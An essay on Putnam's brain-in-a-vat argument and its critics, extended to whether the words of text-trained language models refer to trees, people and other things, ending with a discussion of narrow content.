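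## Putnam's argument that a brain in a vat cannot say it is one

In *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam relies on the requirement that nobody can talk about a kind of thing without some causal contact with it, or with things in terms of which they could describe it. He leads up to it with a story about an ant. His argument doesn't mention selection.

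### The ant and the spilled paint

An ant crawls across sand and leaves a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it wasn't trying to draw anything. Most people agree that it hasn't drawn Churchill, so resemblance isn't enough to make one thing represent another. The same goes for words. If the ant's track had happened to spell "Winston Churchill", it wouldn't have named him.

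The ant seems to lack an intention to depict Churchill. But an artist can intend to draw Churchill only if she can already think about him, so intentions can't explain how thoughts come to be about things.

Putnam argues that mental images, like lines in sand, don't represent anything by themselves. He imagines people on a planet without trees who find what looks like a picture of a tree but was made by spilled paint. One of them looks at it and forms a mental image exactly like that of someone on Earth thinking of a tree. Putnam says that this image doesn't represent a tree. This case is better evidence than that of the ant, which may fail to depict Churchill simply because it understands nothing. The people on the planet can think, but they have had no contact with trees.

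### A machine that talks about apples

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can think by seeing whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Putnam adapts the test to ask whether the machine's words refer to what ours refer to. His machine has no sense organs or limbs, only a program for answering sentences with sentences. It talks well about apples and the scenery of New England, but it couldn't recognise an apple in front of it.

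Putnam thinks that such a machine could pass the test without referring to anything. Two of them could fool each other forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared, and their word "apple" would no more refer to apples than the ant's line refers to Churchill. The machine lacks the links that lead us from seeing an apple to saying "there's an apple", and from deciding to buy apples to buying some.

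The machine is causally connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen them. Putnam considers this link too weak, because the machine would talk in the same way if apples ceased to exist. That can't be the whole reason, since historians can write about Caesar, who no longer exists. But unlike a historian, the machine has never itself interacted with anything its words describe.

### Everyone in a vat, by chance

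In the usual story, an evil scientist removes a person's brain, keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients and connects its nerve endings to a computer. When the brain tries to raise a hand, the computer supplies the sight and feel of a hand going up.

In Putnam's version of this story, all sentient beings are brains in vats and always have been. There is no scientist, because the universe just happens to contain automatic machinery that tends the vats. These changes remove every way the brains' words could have come to refer to trees. The brains never lived among trees, there is nobody outside the vats who could have taught them the word, and no designer who had seen trees wrote the program.

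The machinery gives the brains a shared hallucination, so when one seems to speak, another seems to hear it. They really do communicate, and unlike the talking machine, they have experiences connected to their words. A brain says "tree" when it seems to see a tree, but a computer causes that experience.

Wright (1992) points out in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* that the usual story is compatible with most of our beliefs about the physical world, because the scientist might feed the brain accurate information. Putnam's version contradicts nearly all of them, which makes it useful to a sceptic. The sceptic argues that if you know there are trees, you can work out that you are not in Putnam's universe. But your experience would be the same if you were, so you don't know that you aren't, and therefore you don't know that there are trees.

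Putnam accepts that his story breaks no physical law and fits everything we have experienced. He still thinks that it can't be true, for roughly these reasons:

1. Nobody can refer to a kind of thing without causal contact with it, or with things in terms of which they could describe it.
2. The brains have no such contact with vats. So in their language "vat" doesn't refer to vats.
3. So when one of the brains says "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't saying that it is a brain in a vat. What it does say, if it says anything, is false.
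4. When somebody who isn't in a vat says "I am a brain in a vat", that is false too.
5. So the sentence is false whoever says it.

The second step may look wrong, since each brain is in a vat and couldn't say anything without it. Putnam answers that the brain depends on the vat equally for its use of every word, so the vat has no special connection with the word "vat".

The third step depends on what the brains' words refer to. Putnam suggests three possibilities and doesn't choose between them:

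| What "tree" refers to | When "there is a tree" is true | Why "I am a brain in a vat" is false |
|---|---|---|
| Trees "in the image", as they appear in the hallucination | The brain seems to see a tree | The brain never seems to itself to be in a vat |
| The electronic impulses that cause experiences of trees | Those impulses occur | A brain isn't an electronic impulse |
| The features of the program that produce those impulses | The computer is running those features | A brain isn't a feature of a program |

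In each of these cases, the brain is usually right when it says there is a tree. Putnam also allows that its words might refer to nothing, but then its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" wouldn't be true either.

Putnam compares "I am a brain in a vat" with "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone thinks it, even though any of us might never have existed.

### Which language the speaker is using

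So far the argument shows only that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false whoever says it. As Michael McKinsey explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, an envatted brain that says "I am not a brain in a vat" also says something true, even though it is in a vat.

In 1986 Anthony Brueckner identified the missing premise, which is that my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat. Philosophers call this step *disquotation*, because it removes the quotation marks. Brueckner objected that to use the premise in the sense I need, I must know that I am speaking English and not the language of a brain in a vat, which would already require knowing that I am not in a vat.

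Brueckner objects that I can know that my sentence "I am not in a vat" is true without knowing which situation makes it true. Suppose a passenger sleeps through a flight and wakes to a sign that reads "Welcome to Sydney". She knows that her sentence "I am in Sydney" is true, but she may not know whether she is in the Sydney in Australia or the one in Nova Scotia.

Wright thinks that the argument needs less than this. His version, slightly shortened, is:

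1. In my language, "brain in a vat" means something, and I can use my own words to state what they refer to. So in my language "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.
2. In the language of the envatted brains, "brain in a vat" doesn't refer to brains in vats.
3. So my language is not theirs.
4. If I am one of the envatted brains, my language, if I have one, is theirs.
5. So I am not one of the envatted brains.

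Wright replies to Brueckner that I can know that "snow" refers to snow without knowing which language I am speaking, just as I can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. If externalism is true, I may lack a kind of knowledge that would identify what my words refer to, but the first step doesn't need it.

The argument works only in the first person. If Wright were a brain in a vat in a vault of the British Museum, he could still use his own words to say what they refer to. But other people couldn't conclude from this that his phrase "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats, because their language might not be his.

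Bob Hale objected in 2000 that Wright's second step is circular. If a brain in a vat spoke the words of that step, it would be using "brain in a vat" in its own sense, in which the phrase does refer to whatever the brain uses it for. Only someone outside a vat can use the words to say what the argument requires, so Hale thinks that anyone who relies on the step has already assumed that they aren't in a vat. Wright accepts that a community of brains in vats could work through the same words and convince itself of something true, but he replies that only creatures outside vats could have the thoughts that the argument expresses.

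Even if Wright is correct, the argument seems unlikely to help someone who seriously doubts which language she speaks. One response is that it doesn't have to. Gary Ebbs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, points out that Putnam never claimed to reason without empirical assumptions. The idea of a brain in a vat already relies on a lot of science. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people had to learn that he was wrong before anyone could imagine a computer stimulating a brain to produce experiences. On Ebbs's reading, the argument is for people who start with ordinary beliefs about brains and computers and also accept externalism. It shows them that they can't consistently suppose they have always been in vats.

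McKinsey avoids the circularity in another way. The sceptic's argument assumes you know that having a body rules out being an envatted brain. You can know this only if you have the concept of an envatted brain, and no envatted brain has that concept. So if the sceptic's premise is true, you are not an envatted brain. The sceptic supplied this premise and can hardly object when you use it. McKinsey's conclusion is more modest than Putnam's, because it defeats one sceptical argument and doesn't prove to everyone that they are outside the vats, but it avoids Hale's objection.

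The dispute continues. In *Brains in Vats and Semantic Externalism*, Rinner (2017) argues that two of Brueckner's reconstructions also fail to show that the vat hypothesis is inconsistent with externalism.

### A brain moved last night

Neither side thinks the argument rules out recent envatment. If surgeons moved your brain into a vat last night, your words would keep their meanings for some time, so "I have hands" would be false and "I am a brain in a vat" would be true.

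Wright describes a version of the scenario that would suit a sceptic well. An evil scientist puts many of us in vats, sets up the automatic machinery and then accidentally destroys himself and the rest of the material world. Nearly everything we believe about what exists now would be false. But our words would keep their usual meanings, because the past that gave them those meanings would be unchanged.

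Some philosophers, including Putnam in later work, reply that medicine isn't advanced enough to move a brain into a vat without its owner noticing. That is a good reason to think it hasn't happened, but it relies on beliefs about the world that the sceptic questions. David Christensen argued in 1993 that recent envatment is as serious a problem as Putnam's version. If he is right, Putnam has left the sceptic with much the same argument.

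Recent envatment is more useful than the original story for the question of whether meaning requires a history. Suppose that two brains in neighbouring vats are physically alike and receive the same signals. The first has always been in a vat, and surgeons moved the second from a skull last night. Both think "I am a brain in a vat". On Putnam's requirement, the second brain's thought is true and the first's is false or meaningless. The brains match in their present state and surroundings, so only their pasts can explain the difference. The Twin Earth case does not isolate the past in this way.

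The newcomer's words might not keep their meanings forever. Wright describes a similar change, in which he fears that somebody will move him, without his noticing, to a planet that duplicates Earth in every event. If he stayed for ten years, his word "Edinburgh" would come to refer to the duplicate city. Yet at any time he could argue that his word "Edinburgh" refers to Edinburgh, that it doesn't for people who have been on the other planet for ten years, and that he therefore hasn't been there that long. The same words would be equally convincing on both planets, so they can't reassure him. He hopes that the thought he has now is true, but ten years later he couldn't tell whether the same words still expressed it.

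Wright thinks Putnam's brains differ from this case because their situation never changes, so their words cannot have stopped expressing a thought they once expressed.

### Whether reference needs contact

Anyone who rejects the requirement of causal contact can reject the argument. As Wright notes, Putnam doesn't need a full causal theory of reference, on which causes settle what every word refers to. He needs only the claim that words such as "elephant" couldn't refer to elephants without some causal link to them.

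Even so, some words seem to refer without any such causal link. We can talk about the number seven, which has never caused anything. Jackman's second Swampman, who might think about toasters on a planet that has none, raises the same question about vats. A vat is a large container for liquid, made of any material. If an envatted brain could think about containers and liquids, it could combine them into the idea of a vat without ever coming across one. Putnam's requirement allows for such descriptions, so he has to say that the brain's words "container" and "liquid" also refer only to images, impulses or features of the program. This is plausible for "liquid", less clear for words about shape and space, and even less clear for words such as "cause".

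A brain that can think about causes can come close to describing its own position. Thomas Nagel argued in 1986 that if Putnam is right, a sceptic should say, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth about what I am." Joshua Thorpe and Wright spelled out such a worry in 2022, that there are facts of great importance to us whose parts we can't refer to because of how we are placed in relation to them. Stating this requires concepts such as thinking and reference, but not the concept of a vat. Ebbs doubts that an externalist can make sense of the idea, since it requires there to be things that others have words for but that can't be described in terms of anything we could locate in space and time. That seems a fair objection to some versions of the worry. But Putnam's brains are in the position Thorpe and Wright describe, and we had no difficulty understanding that example.

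The worry also bears on Putnam's aim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, he was arguing against metaphysical realism. Wright describes this as the view that the world is so independent of thought that even our best possible theory might be false. If the view implies that everyone could be a brain in a vat, but in fact nobody could be, the view is in trouble. Wright replies that Putnam can refute only possibilities we can understand, and a realist can say that the real danger is one we can't understand.

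In *Brains in a Vat* (1992), Kirk Ludwig instead argues that Putnam's account, together with assumptions Putnam makes along the way, implies that we can't know what we mean, and that repairing this undermines Putnam's case for the theory. Wright answers worries about self-knowledge much as Davidson does. They argue that the outside facts that settle what a belief is about also settle the content of the thinker's belief that she has it, so the second belief can't easily be wrong about the first. This would protect ordinary self-knowledge, but it doesn't give us a reason to accept the requirement of contact. For that, Putnam relies mainly on examples such as the spilled paint.

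### Chalmers and a world made of computation

David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion by another route in "The Matrix as Metaphysics", an essay that he wrote in 2003 for the website of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated world. Chalmers thinks that someone who has always lived in such a simulation isn't massively deceived. On his view, the hypothesis that we are in one comes to three claims about reality:

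1. Physical processes are at bottom computational.
2. Our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it.
3. Beings outside physical space created it.

All three claims would be surprising, but none of them implies that there are no trees. When physicists discovered that solid tables are mostly empty space, nobody concluded that there were no tables. Similarly, Chalmers says, if computation underlies physics, then trees exist and consist of computation. (In Putnam's version, where the machinery arose by chance, the claim about creators drops out.)

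On this view, the envatted brain's word "tree" refers to whatever in the computer plays the role of a tree, which is close to Putnam's suggestion about features of the program. But Chalmers thinks we might be in a vat, and that we can state this possibility in terms such as "computation" and "cause", whose meanings don't depend on our surroundings. He also thinks that even if we are in a vat, most of our beliefs are true.

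A natural objection to Chalmers is that simulated rain makes nothing wet. He can reply that it makes nothing in our world wet, but the brain's word "wet" isn't about our world. In the brain's language, something is wet when it stands in the right relation to what the brain calls "water".

The way the computer works also affects how many of the brain's beliefs are true. If it simulates a forest in full detail and keeps track of each tree whether or not a brain is looking at it, a brain that believes there is an oak behind the hill can be right, or wrong if the program has put a beech there. But a program might calculate only what a brain is about to see. Nothing in the computer would then correspond to the tree behind the hill until a brain went to look, and many beliefs about unseen things would be false. Putnam's first candidate, that the brain's words refer to trees in the image, has a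 similar problem, because it is hard to see how the brain could be wrong about a tree it seems to see. If the brain's states have content, they must be able to misrepresent, and this is easier to explain if the program keeps track of things independently of the brain's impressions.

Chalmers's reassurance doesn't apply to a brain that surgeons put in a vat last night. Its word "tree" still refers to the trees it grew up with, so if it now thinks it sees a tree, it is mistaken.

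### How the vat differs from the swamp

Swampman and the lifelong vat brain are both cut off from the trees they seem to have known, but in different ways:

| | Has a past | Past contact with trees | Trees nearby now |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person in a wood | yes | yes | yes |
| A brain moved to a vat last night | yes | yes | no |
| A lifelong vat brain | yes | no | no |
| Swampman in a wood, newly formed | no | no | yes |

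A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has had regular contact with a computer but none with trees. Swampman has no past contact with anything, though trees surround it as soon as it forms. So the vat case doesn't show that Swampman's word "tree" is meaningless, because someone could agree with Putnam that reference needs contact and add that present contact is enough.

Davidson thought that meaning requires past contact, and that a second creature must help settle what a word is about. The vat brains can meet both conditions. Two of them may have reacted for years to the same feature of the program and to each other's reactions, so their responses have a common cause even though there is no tree. So Davidson could allow that they have thoughts about something other than trees, while denying that a new Swampman has any thoughts at all.

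If the brains in Putnam's universe came about by chance, as its machinery did, then like Swampman they have no evolutionary history, which matters to philosophers who ground content in selection. By Millikan's strict standard, the brains would have no real beliefs, even about the program. On Shea's less strict account, their states might have content, because the computer has given each brain years of feedback, which could have stabilised the responses that worked.

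The difference between the lifelong vat brain and Swampman is clearest if somebody puts the brain into a body and takes it to a wood. It looks at an oak and says "there is a tree". If its word "tree" still refers to features of a program, the sentence is false. Swampman, newly formed beside it, says the same words. If meaning requires past contact, Swampman's words don't mean anything yet, so they can't be false.

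## Whether a language model is in the position of a brain in a vat

A model that has only processed text looks a lot like Putnam's brain in a vat, since both use the word "tree" fluently without having come across a tree. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) concludes that the language models of the time were "no more than the Brain in a Vat", because developers build them by statistical modelling of text.

### What each one is connected to

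| | Putnam's lifelong vat brain | A model trained only on text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | Machinery that arose by chance | People who wrote the text |
| Have trees affected the inputs? | No | Yes, through the writers |
| What its actions can change | Its own next experiences | In pre-training, nothing; in use, whatever a reader does as a result |
| Length of confinement | Its whole existence | Its whole existence |

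A language model has always been confined, like a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat. A brain that surgeons moved into a vat last night would still have words it learned outside, but the model has none.

A brain in a vat and a language model differ in what they can do. The computer running the vat responds to what the brain tries to do, so the brain can learn what follows from its own actions. A language model can't learn this way in pre-training, because the next token in the text is the one the writer used, whatever the model guesses. Once people start using the model, though, it can have effects that an envatted brain can't, such as leading someone to plant an oak.

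The most important difference is where the inputs come from. In Putnam's version, nothing that had ever encountered a tree helped to produce the brain's inputs. A language model's training text was written by people who climbed trees, drew them and sold the timber, so trees have helped to shape the model's weights. The model is closer to the brain in the usual version of the story, in which somebody outside the vat knows what trees are.

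Putnam thought his talking machine's link to apples, through its programmers, was too weak. Like the machine, a finished language model would go on talking in the same way if apples ceased to exist. But the model's link is richer, because its weights depend on the reports of a vast number of people, not only on what a few programmers knew. Whether that link is enough depends on what "tree" refers to when a model prints it. There are three main answers, much like the ones Putnam considered for the brain.

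### Trees, through the people who wrote about them

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) begins with a version of Putnam's ant. At a picnic, some ants happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

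Luke's message can be false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only if it refers to him. Yet the only sentence Luke has read about Peano was wrong, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because of a chain of people who have used it, leading back to Peano himself, and not because of what Luke knows.

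The premise behind the first answer is that reference passes along such chains, even to people who have never met the thing and couldn't recognise it. If a model trains on the sentence that Luke read and then prints the same claim, its word "Peano" has the same chain behind it. Mandelkern and Linzen use this history to answer the common objection that a model's inputs are only arrangements of symbols, which don't determine what the symbols refer to. It doesn't matter that the model has no access to the history, because Luke is wrong about the history of his own word and it still refers. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because a model might not belong to our speech community in the right way.

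Their closing example is close to a brain in a vat. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. He has had much less experience than the vat brain, which has spent its life apparently surrounded by trees and houses, but he has a better claim to be talking about trees because the people at the other end of the screen have seen them. The example is less helpful as a guide to language models, since Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he means what he sends.

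If this answer is right, Putnam's argument doesn't apply to models. A model's sentence "language models learn from text" can be true, unlike the vat brain's "I am a brain in a vat", because the model's words refer to what ours do.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history involves too many things to determine which one it refers to. Our word "water" goes back to encounters with H2O and not with XYZ, which helps explain why it doesn't refer to XYZ. But everyone who has encountered water has also encountered oxygen, so the history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. The same problem arises for "tree", since everyone who has encountered a tree has encountered bark. Saying that we defer to chemists doesn't help, because they ask for glasses of water like anyone else, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies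 with the experiment.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that history alone gives words their reference in the first place. But a model may not need to solve it. By the time the model is trained, people have somehow settled that "tree" refers to trees and not to bark, and the model only has to inherit that reference.

Something must then make the model's use of a name a continuation of ours. Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, thought the speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark learned it through the usual chain of speakers, but isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Ostertag accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring,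 but he doubts that either condition holds.

Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that a model's design can substitute for the intention, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them. This seems right in the aardvark case, since a model that started using "Napoleon" for an aardvark would predict the text badly, and gradient descent would correct it.

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, replies that the texts supply only data about which words follow which. You could count how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books without considering what the books say. But what a model learns about "Napoleon" depends on what people wrote about Napoleon, and so partly on what he did. Some of Wheeler's evidence is also weak because it consists of ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works, though he defends these as summaries of what developers have published.

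### Patterns of text

Putnam suggested that the vat brain's word "tree" might refer to the features of the program that give the brain experiences of trees. By the same reasoning, a language model's word "tree" would refer to whatever regularly leads the model to print it, which is other text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the best support for comparing a language model to a brain in a vat, although they think the outputs don't refer to anything. They argue that developers train models to predict tokens throughout training, so any beliefs a model has would be about how tokens correlate. They add that the same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein data, and that nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language. This second point is weaker than it seems, because the impulses in the optic nerve don't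 indicate that they come from light either, yet people still see trees.

The second answer, that the model's words are about patterns in text, overlooks what those patterns depend on. For example, "oak" and "acorn" occur together because acorns grow on oaks. To say that the model's words are about the patterns is a bit like saying that an astronomer who works from photographs is studying photographs. Putnam's case is different because nothing in his universe lies behind the program that the brain's words could be about instead.

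If a language model's words referred to patterns of text, it would also be hard to say when its sentences were false. "Oaks are taller than daisies" can't be about such patterns in any simple way, because patterns have no height. If we also reinterpret "taller" so that the sentence is true when it fits what people write, then "swallowed chewing gum stays in the body for years" is true in the model's language as long as enough people repeat the myth. It is hard to accept that someone who asked about gum and got this answer would not have been told something false. It is less odd to say that the activations behind the answer track only text, but whether they do depends on what function training gave them.

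### Nothing at all

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the third answer with two premises. A word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and language models don't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example in which a speaker called Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her word refers to, even though her listeners understood it differently. The authors think the point applies to unambiguous words too, since any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. They require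 only implicit intentions of the sort a small child has, not conscious ones.

To support the second premise, they point out that software splits text into tokens by how often strings of characters occur, whether or not those strings mean anything. The token for "bat" has the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. On their view, we read meaning into a model's sentences by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as we might with an ant's trail. They call this *ersatz meaning*.

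But they require fairly little for an implicit intention. The speaker needs an inner state that represents one meaning rather than another and that leads to the words. Models have states that at least resemble this. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" each time, but later layers change the list according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT, in which the lists for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. They also suggest a test for which meaning a model is using when it prints "Kim won't eat the kiwi". If "kiwi" means the bird, words for other birds should have had a higher probability at that point in the sentence.

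Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these clusters reflect only which words occur together. The dispute is then about whether the activations represent anything, and the bat example doesn't settle that. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, there may be no fact about which kind of bat it is. That isn't a good reason to think there is no fact when the model has just answered a question about flying mammals.

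They also allow an exception that might cover language models. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her word "bat" then means whatever the speaker meant by it. They think such cases are rare among people. A model might do something like this all the time, but it has millions of earlier speakers to defer to instead of one. They point out that many people are called Muhammad, so if a model simply passes the name on, it isn't clear whom the name refers to.

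### Words without thoughts

A word has a meaning before any given speaker uses it. A recorded announcement that the next train is on time can be false because English speakers have given the words their meanings, even though the recording has no thoughts. Nobody gave a meaning to a firing pattern in a brain or an activation in a network before it occurred, so any content it has must come from somewhere else. So a model's sentences could be about trees even if none of its internal states were.

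Grindrod argues from this difference that models' words are meaningful. He relies partly on Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers deal with the named thing and can add to what people know about it, while consumers use the name and the information that comes with it. Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On Grindrod's view, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

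On the other theory, Millikan's, speakers go on using a word because it helps them and their hearers, and the word gets its function from this history, not from what is in the mind of whoever uses it today. An ant's trail has no such history, since the ant would have crawled the same way if the word had never existed. A model prints "tree" because people have used the word, and Grindrod thinks the model's training also makes it sensitive to their reasons for using it.

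He denies that this holds for a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. But if the word's history is what matters, it is hard to see why such a program, or a parrot that learned "tree" from its owner, should be excluded. It seems better to accept that the parrot's word means tree but deny that the parrot has told anyone anything about trees. Mandelkern and Linzen draw a similar distinction between what a word refers to and what a speaker refers to, and discuss only the first.

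Wheeler argues that the designers supply the missing purpose. In his view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true ones. Likewise, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be right without having any intentions, because somebody designed it to display the temperature. Similarly, Wheeler shares an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the message is about one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

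However, the bank's message is about the right Samuel because one of the two men once filled in a form, and nothing like that form connects each name in a chatbot's answer to a person. The aim of producing true sentences also presupposes that the sentences mean something. The designers' intentions may explain why we can treat a chatbot's output as an answer that could be wrong, but the words still need to get their meaning from the language.

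A language model might have no thoughts and still print words that are about trees. The brain in a vat, by contrast, presumably has thoughts, but neither its words nor those of the other brains have ever been linked to trees.

### Minds without senses

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a language model's lack of senses doesn't rule out thought. If it did, the question about the model's internal states would be easy. He starts from a case described by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna says that the man would still affirm that he exists.

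The floating man has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers goes further and imagines a *pure thinker*, which can think but has never had any senses or even mental images. His argument is roughly this:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, for example one that proves there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.
3. We have no good reason to think that pure thinkers are impossible.
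4. So thinking doesn't require senses.

For the third step, he considers several views that connect thought with the senses, the body or the surroundings, and finds that the evidence for each supports a claim about only some thoughts. The concept of red may consist partly of sensory experience, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. Likewise, Twin Earth suggests that thoughts about water need a link to water, but not that thoughts about arithmetic need a link to anything.

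Someone might still object that a pure thinker only seems conceivable. People could once imagine water that wasn't H2O, and thought might likewise turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers doubts this, and replies that even if it did, a being that met all our other requirements for thinking would be on a par with a thinker. Philosophers who ground content in history complain instead that Chalmers doesn't explain what makes the pure thinker's state about two rather than about three or nothing. He says that he isn't offering a theory of content.

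Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully understand "red" and could think about Barack Obama only by description, if at all. If it also received text, it could think about Obama much as newspaper readers do, but it still couldn't fully understand "red". He adds that two physically identical text-reading beings, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids by "water". He argues that language models' lack of senses is no reason to deny that they think, though he doesn't claim that they do.

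A brain in a vat has almost the opposite limits to a language model. It has seemed to see green leaves all its life and can fully understand "green" as a word for how things look, but if Putnam is right, it can't refer to a leaf.

### Changing what lies behind the text

To put a model in exactly the position of Putnam's brain, we have to change where its text came from. Suppose a random disturbance in a computer's memory happens to produce, character for character, the text that an ordinary model trained on. A second model trains on this random text and ends up with the same weights. It has a complete training history, but no writer or tree played any part in producing its text. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument wouldn't apply to this model, because there are no earlier uses of "tree" for it to continue.

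Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe another pair of models with the same weights. One trains on English, and the other on a language with the same syntax but wildly different meanings. They conclude that training doesn't respond to meaning. An externalist can accept that the weights would match and still say that the two models mean different things, as Oscar1 and his double do. Keeping the texts the same is also harder than it sounds. If "tree" meant fish and nothing else changed, people would not write that trees lose their leaves in autumn.

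Suppose novelists wrote all the training text, but only about an invented planet where herds of "velks" graze beside the rivers. The model's word "velk" refers to nothing, like "Prometheus". But "river" can still refer to rivers, because the novelists learned the word from real ones. If the text instead described a detailed computer simulation of the planet, then by Chalmers's reasoning about *The Matrix*, "velk" might refer to the simulated animals.

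A model that trains on another model's output has a longer causal chain behind its words. Its words can borrow their reference from the first model's words, as people borrow the reference of "Aristotle" from others who never met him, but only if the first model's words refer to something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point when they say that a photograph of an ant's trail has no more meaning than the trail.

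Repeating the process many times causes a further problem. Suppose each generation of models trains only on text from the last, and one of them mixes up elms and beeches. Foresters would notice and correct this, but the chain contains only consumers of the words, so the mistake could persist. After enough generations, it would be unclear whether "beech" still referred to beeches. In Wright's example, "Edinburgh" changes its reference because he lives near the duplicate city. The models have no such contact with either kind of tree, so their word may be more likely to lose its reference than to acquire a new one.

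### A system that sees, searches and acts

As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, by 2026 many systems combine a language model with web search or other retrieval, external memory and tools, and some can act on a computer or in the physical world. One such system might have a camera and be able to place orders online.

This system has the links with perception and action that Putnam's talking machine lacked. If a frost destroyed this year's apple crop, a search would find the reports and the system's answers would change. Web search mostly supplies text, but that text depends on how things are now, and the camera provides a link to the world that doesn't go through a writer.

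Whether the system is like a brain recently let out of a vat depends on what its words meant before it had a camera. A lifelong vat brain's first report of a real tree is false if "tree" still refers to features of the program. If the system's words referred to patterns of text, it is in the same position, and it would need time among real trees before its words referred to anything else. If its words already referred to trees, through the people who wrote its training text, its first report can be true. It is then more like Izzy on the day he leaves the chamber, when he has to learn what trees look like but can already talk about them. If its words meant nothing because it has no intentions, a camera alone won't give them a meaning.

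The comparison with a released brain is imperfect in other ways too. Developers train many of these systems on images as well as text, so some have never been confined to text. A released brain would go on learning, and the wood would gradually change what its words refer to, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Unless the system keeps notes or its developers train it again, nothing the camera picks up today will affect how it uses the word "tree" tomorrow.

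## Content that depends only on present structure

When Swampman sees a low branch, it ducks just as Davidson would have. When Oscar1 and Oscar2 are thirsty, both walk to the tap. Internalists think that such pairs act alike because they share *narrow content*, which is content that intrinsic duplicates must share. Many internalists accept that the two also differ in *wide content*, which can vary between duplicates because it depends on surroundings or past. If narrow content exists and helps explain action, at least one kind of meaning doesn't need a history.

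### Why duplicates should share something

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for narrow content in 1987. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of their content. Oscar1 turns on the tap because of what he believes about water.
2. What a thing can cause depends only on its intrinsic properties.
3. Wide content isn't an intrinsic property.
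4. So mental states must also have narrow content.

The claim about causes relies on comparing things in the same conditions. Lifting 100 kilograms on the Moon doesn't show that an astronaut is stronger than someone who fails to lift the same mass on Earth. Likewise, Oscar1 gets H2O from his tap and Oscar2 gets XYZ, but either would get what the other gets if they swapped kitchens. Tyler Burge replied that we usually identify a thing's powers relative to its normal environment. For example, we would distinguish a heart from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. By 1995 Fodor himself no longer thought that psychology needed narrow content.

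Saul Kripke's story of Pierre supports a separate argument. In France, Pierre forms a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there and concludes that "London is not pretty", without realising that Londres and London are the same city. His beliefs have contradictory wide contents, yet he hasn't reasoned badly. We seem to need a content that reflects how the city appears to him. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world according to Pierre, but he doubts that this description has to be narrow.

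### Functions and inferences

Fodor suggested that a narrow content is a function from surroundings to wide contents. If n is the narrow content of the belief that both Oscars express as "water is wet", then

n(Earth) = H2O is wet

n(Twin Earth) = XYZ is wet

The surroundings have to include those in which the thinker acquired the concept. Otherwise, moving Oscar1 to Twin Earth overnight would change his beliefs. So the function itself is narrow, but one of its inputs is the thinker's past, which Swampman lacks.

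Fodor's proposal has two other difficulties. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ. "Lake Superior is full of water" is then true when Oscar2 thinks it and false when Oscar1 does, so their shared narrow content has no truth conditions of its own. Fodor also acknowledged that we can't state a narrow content in English, because English words have wide contents.

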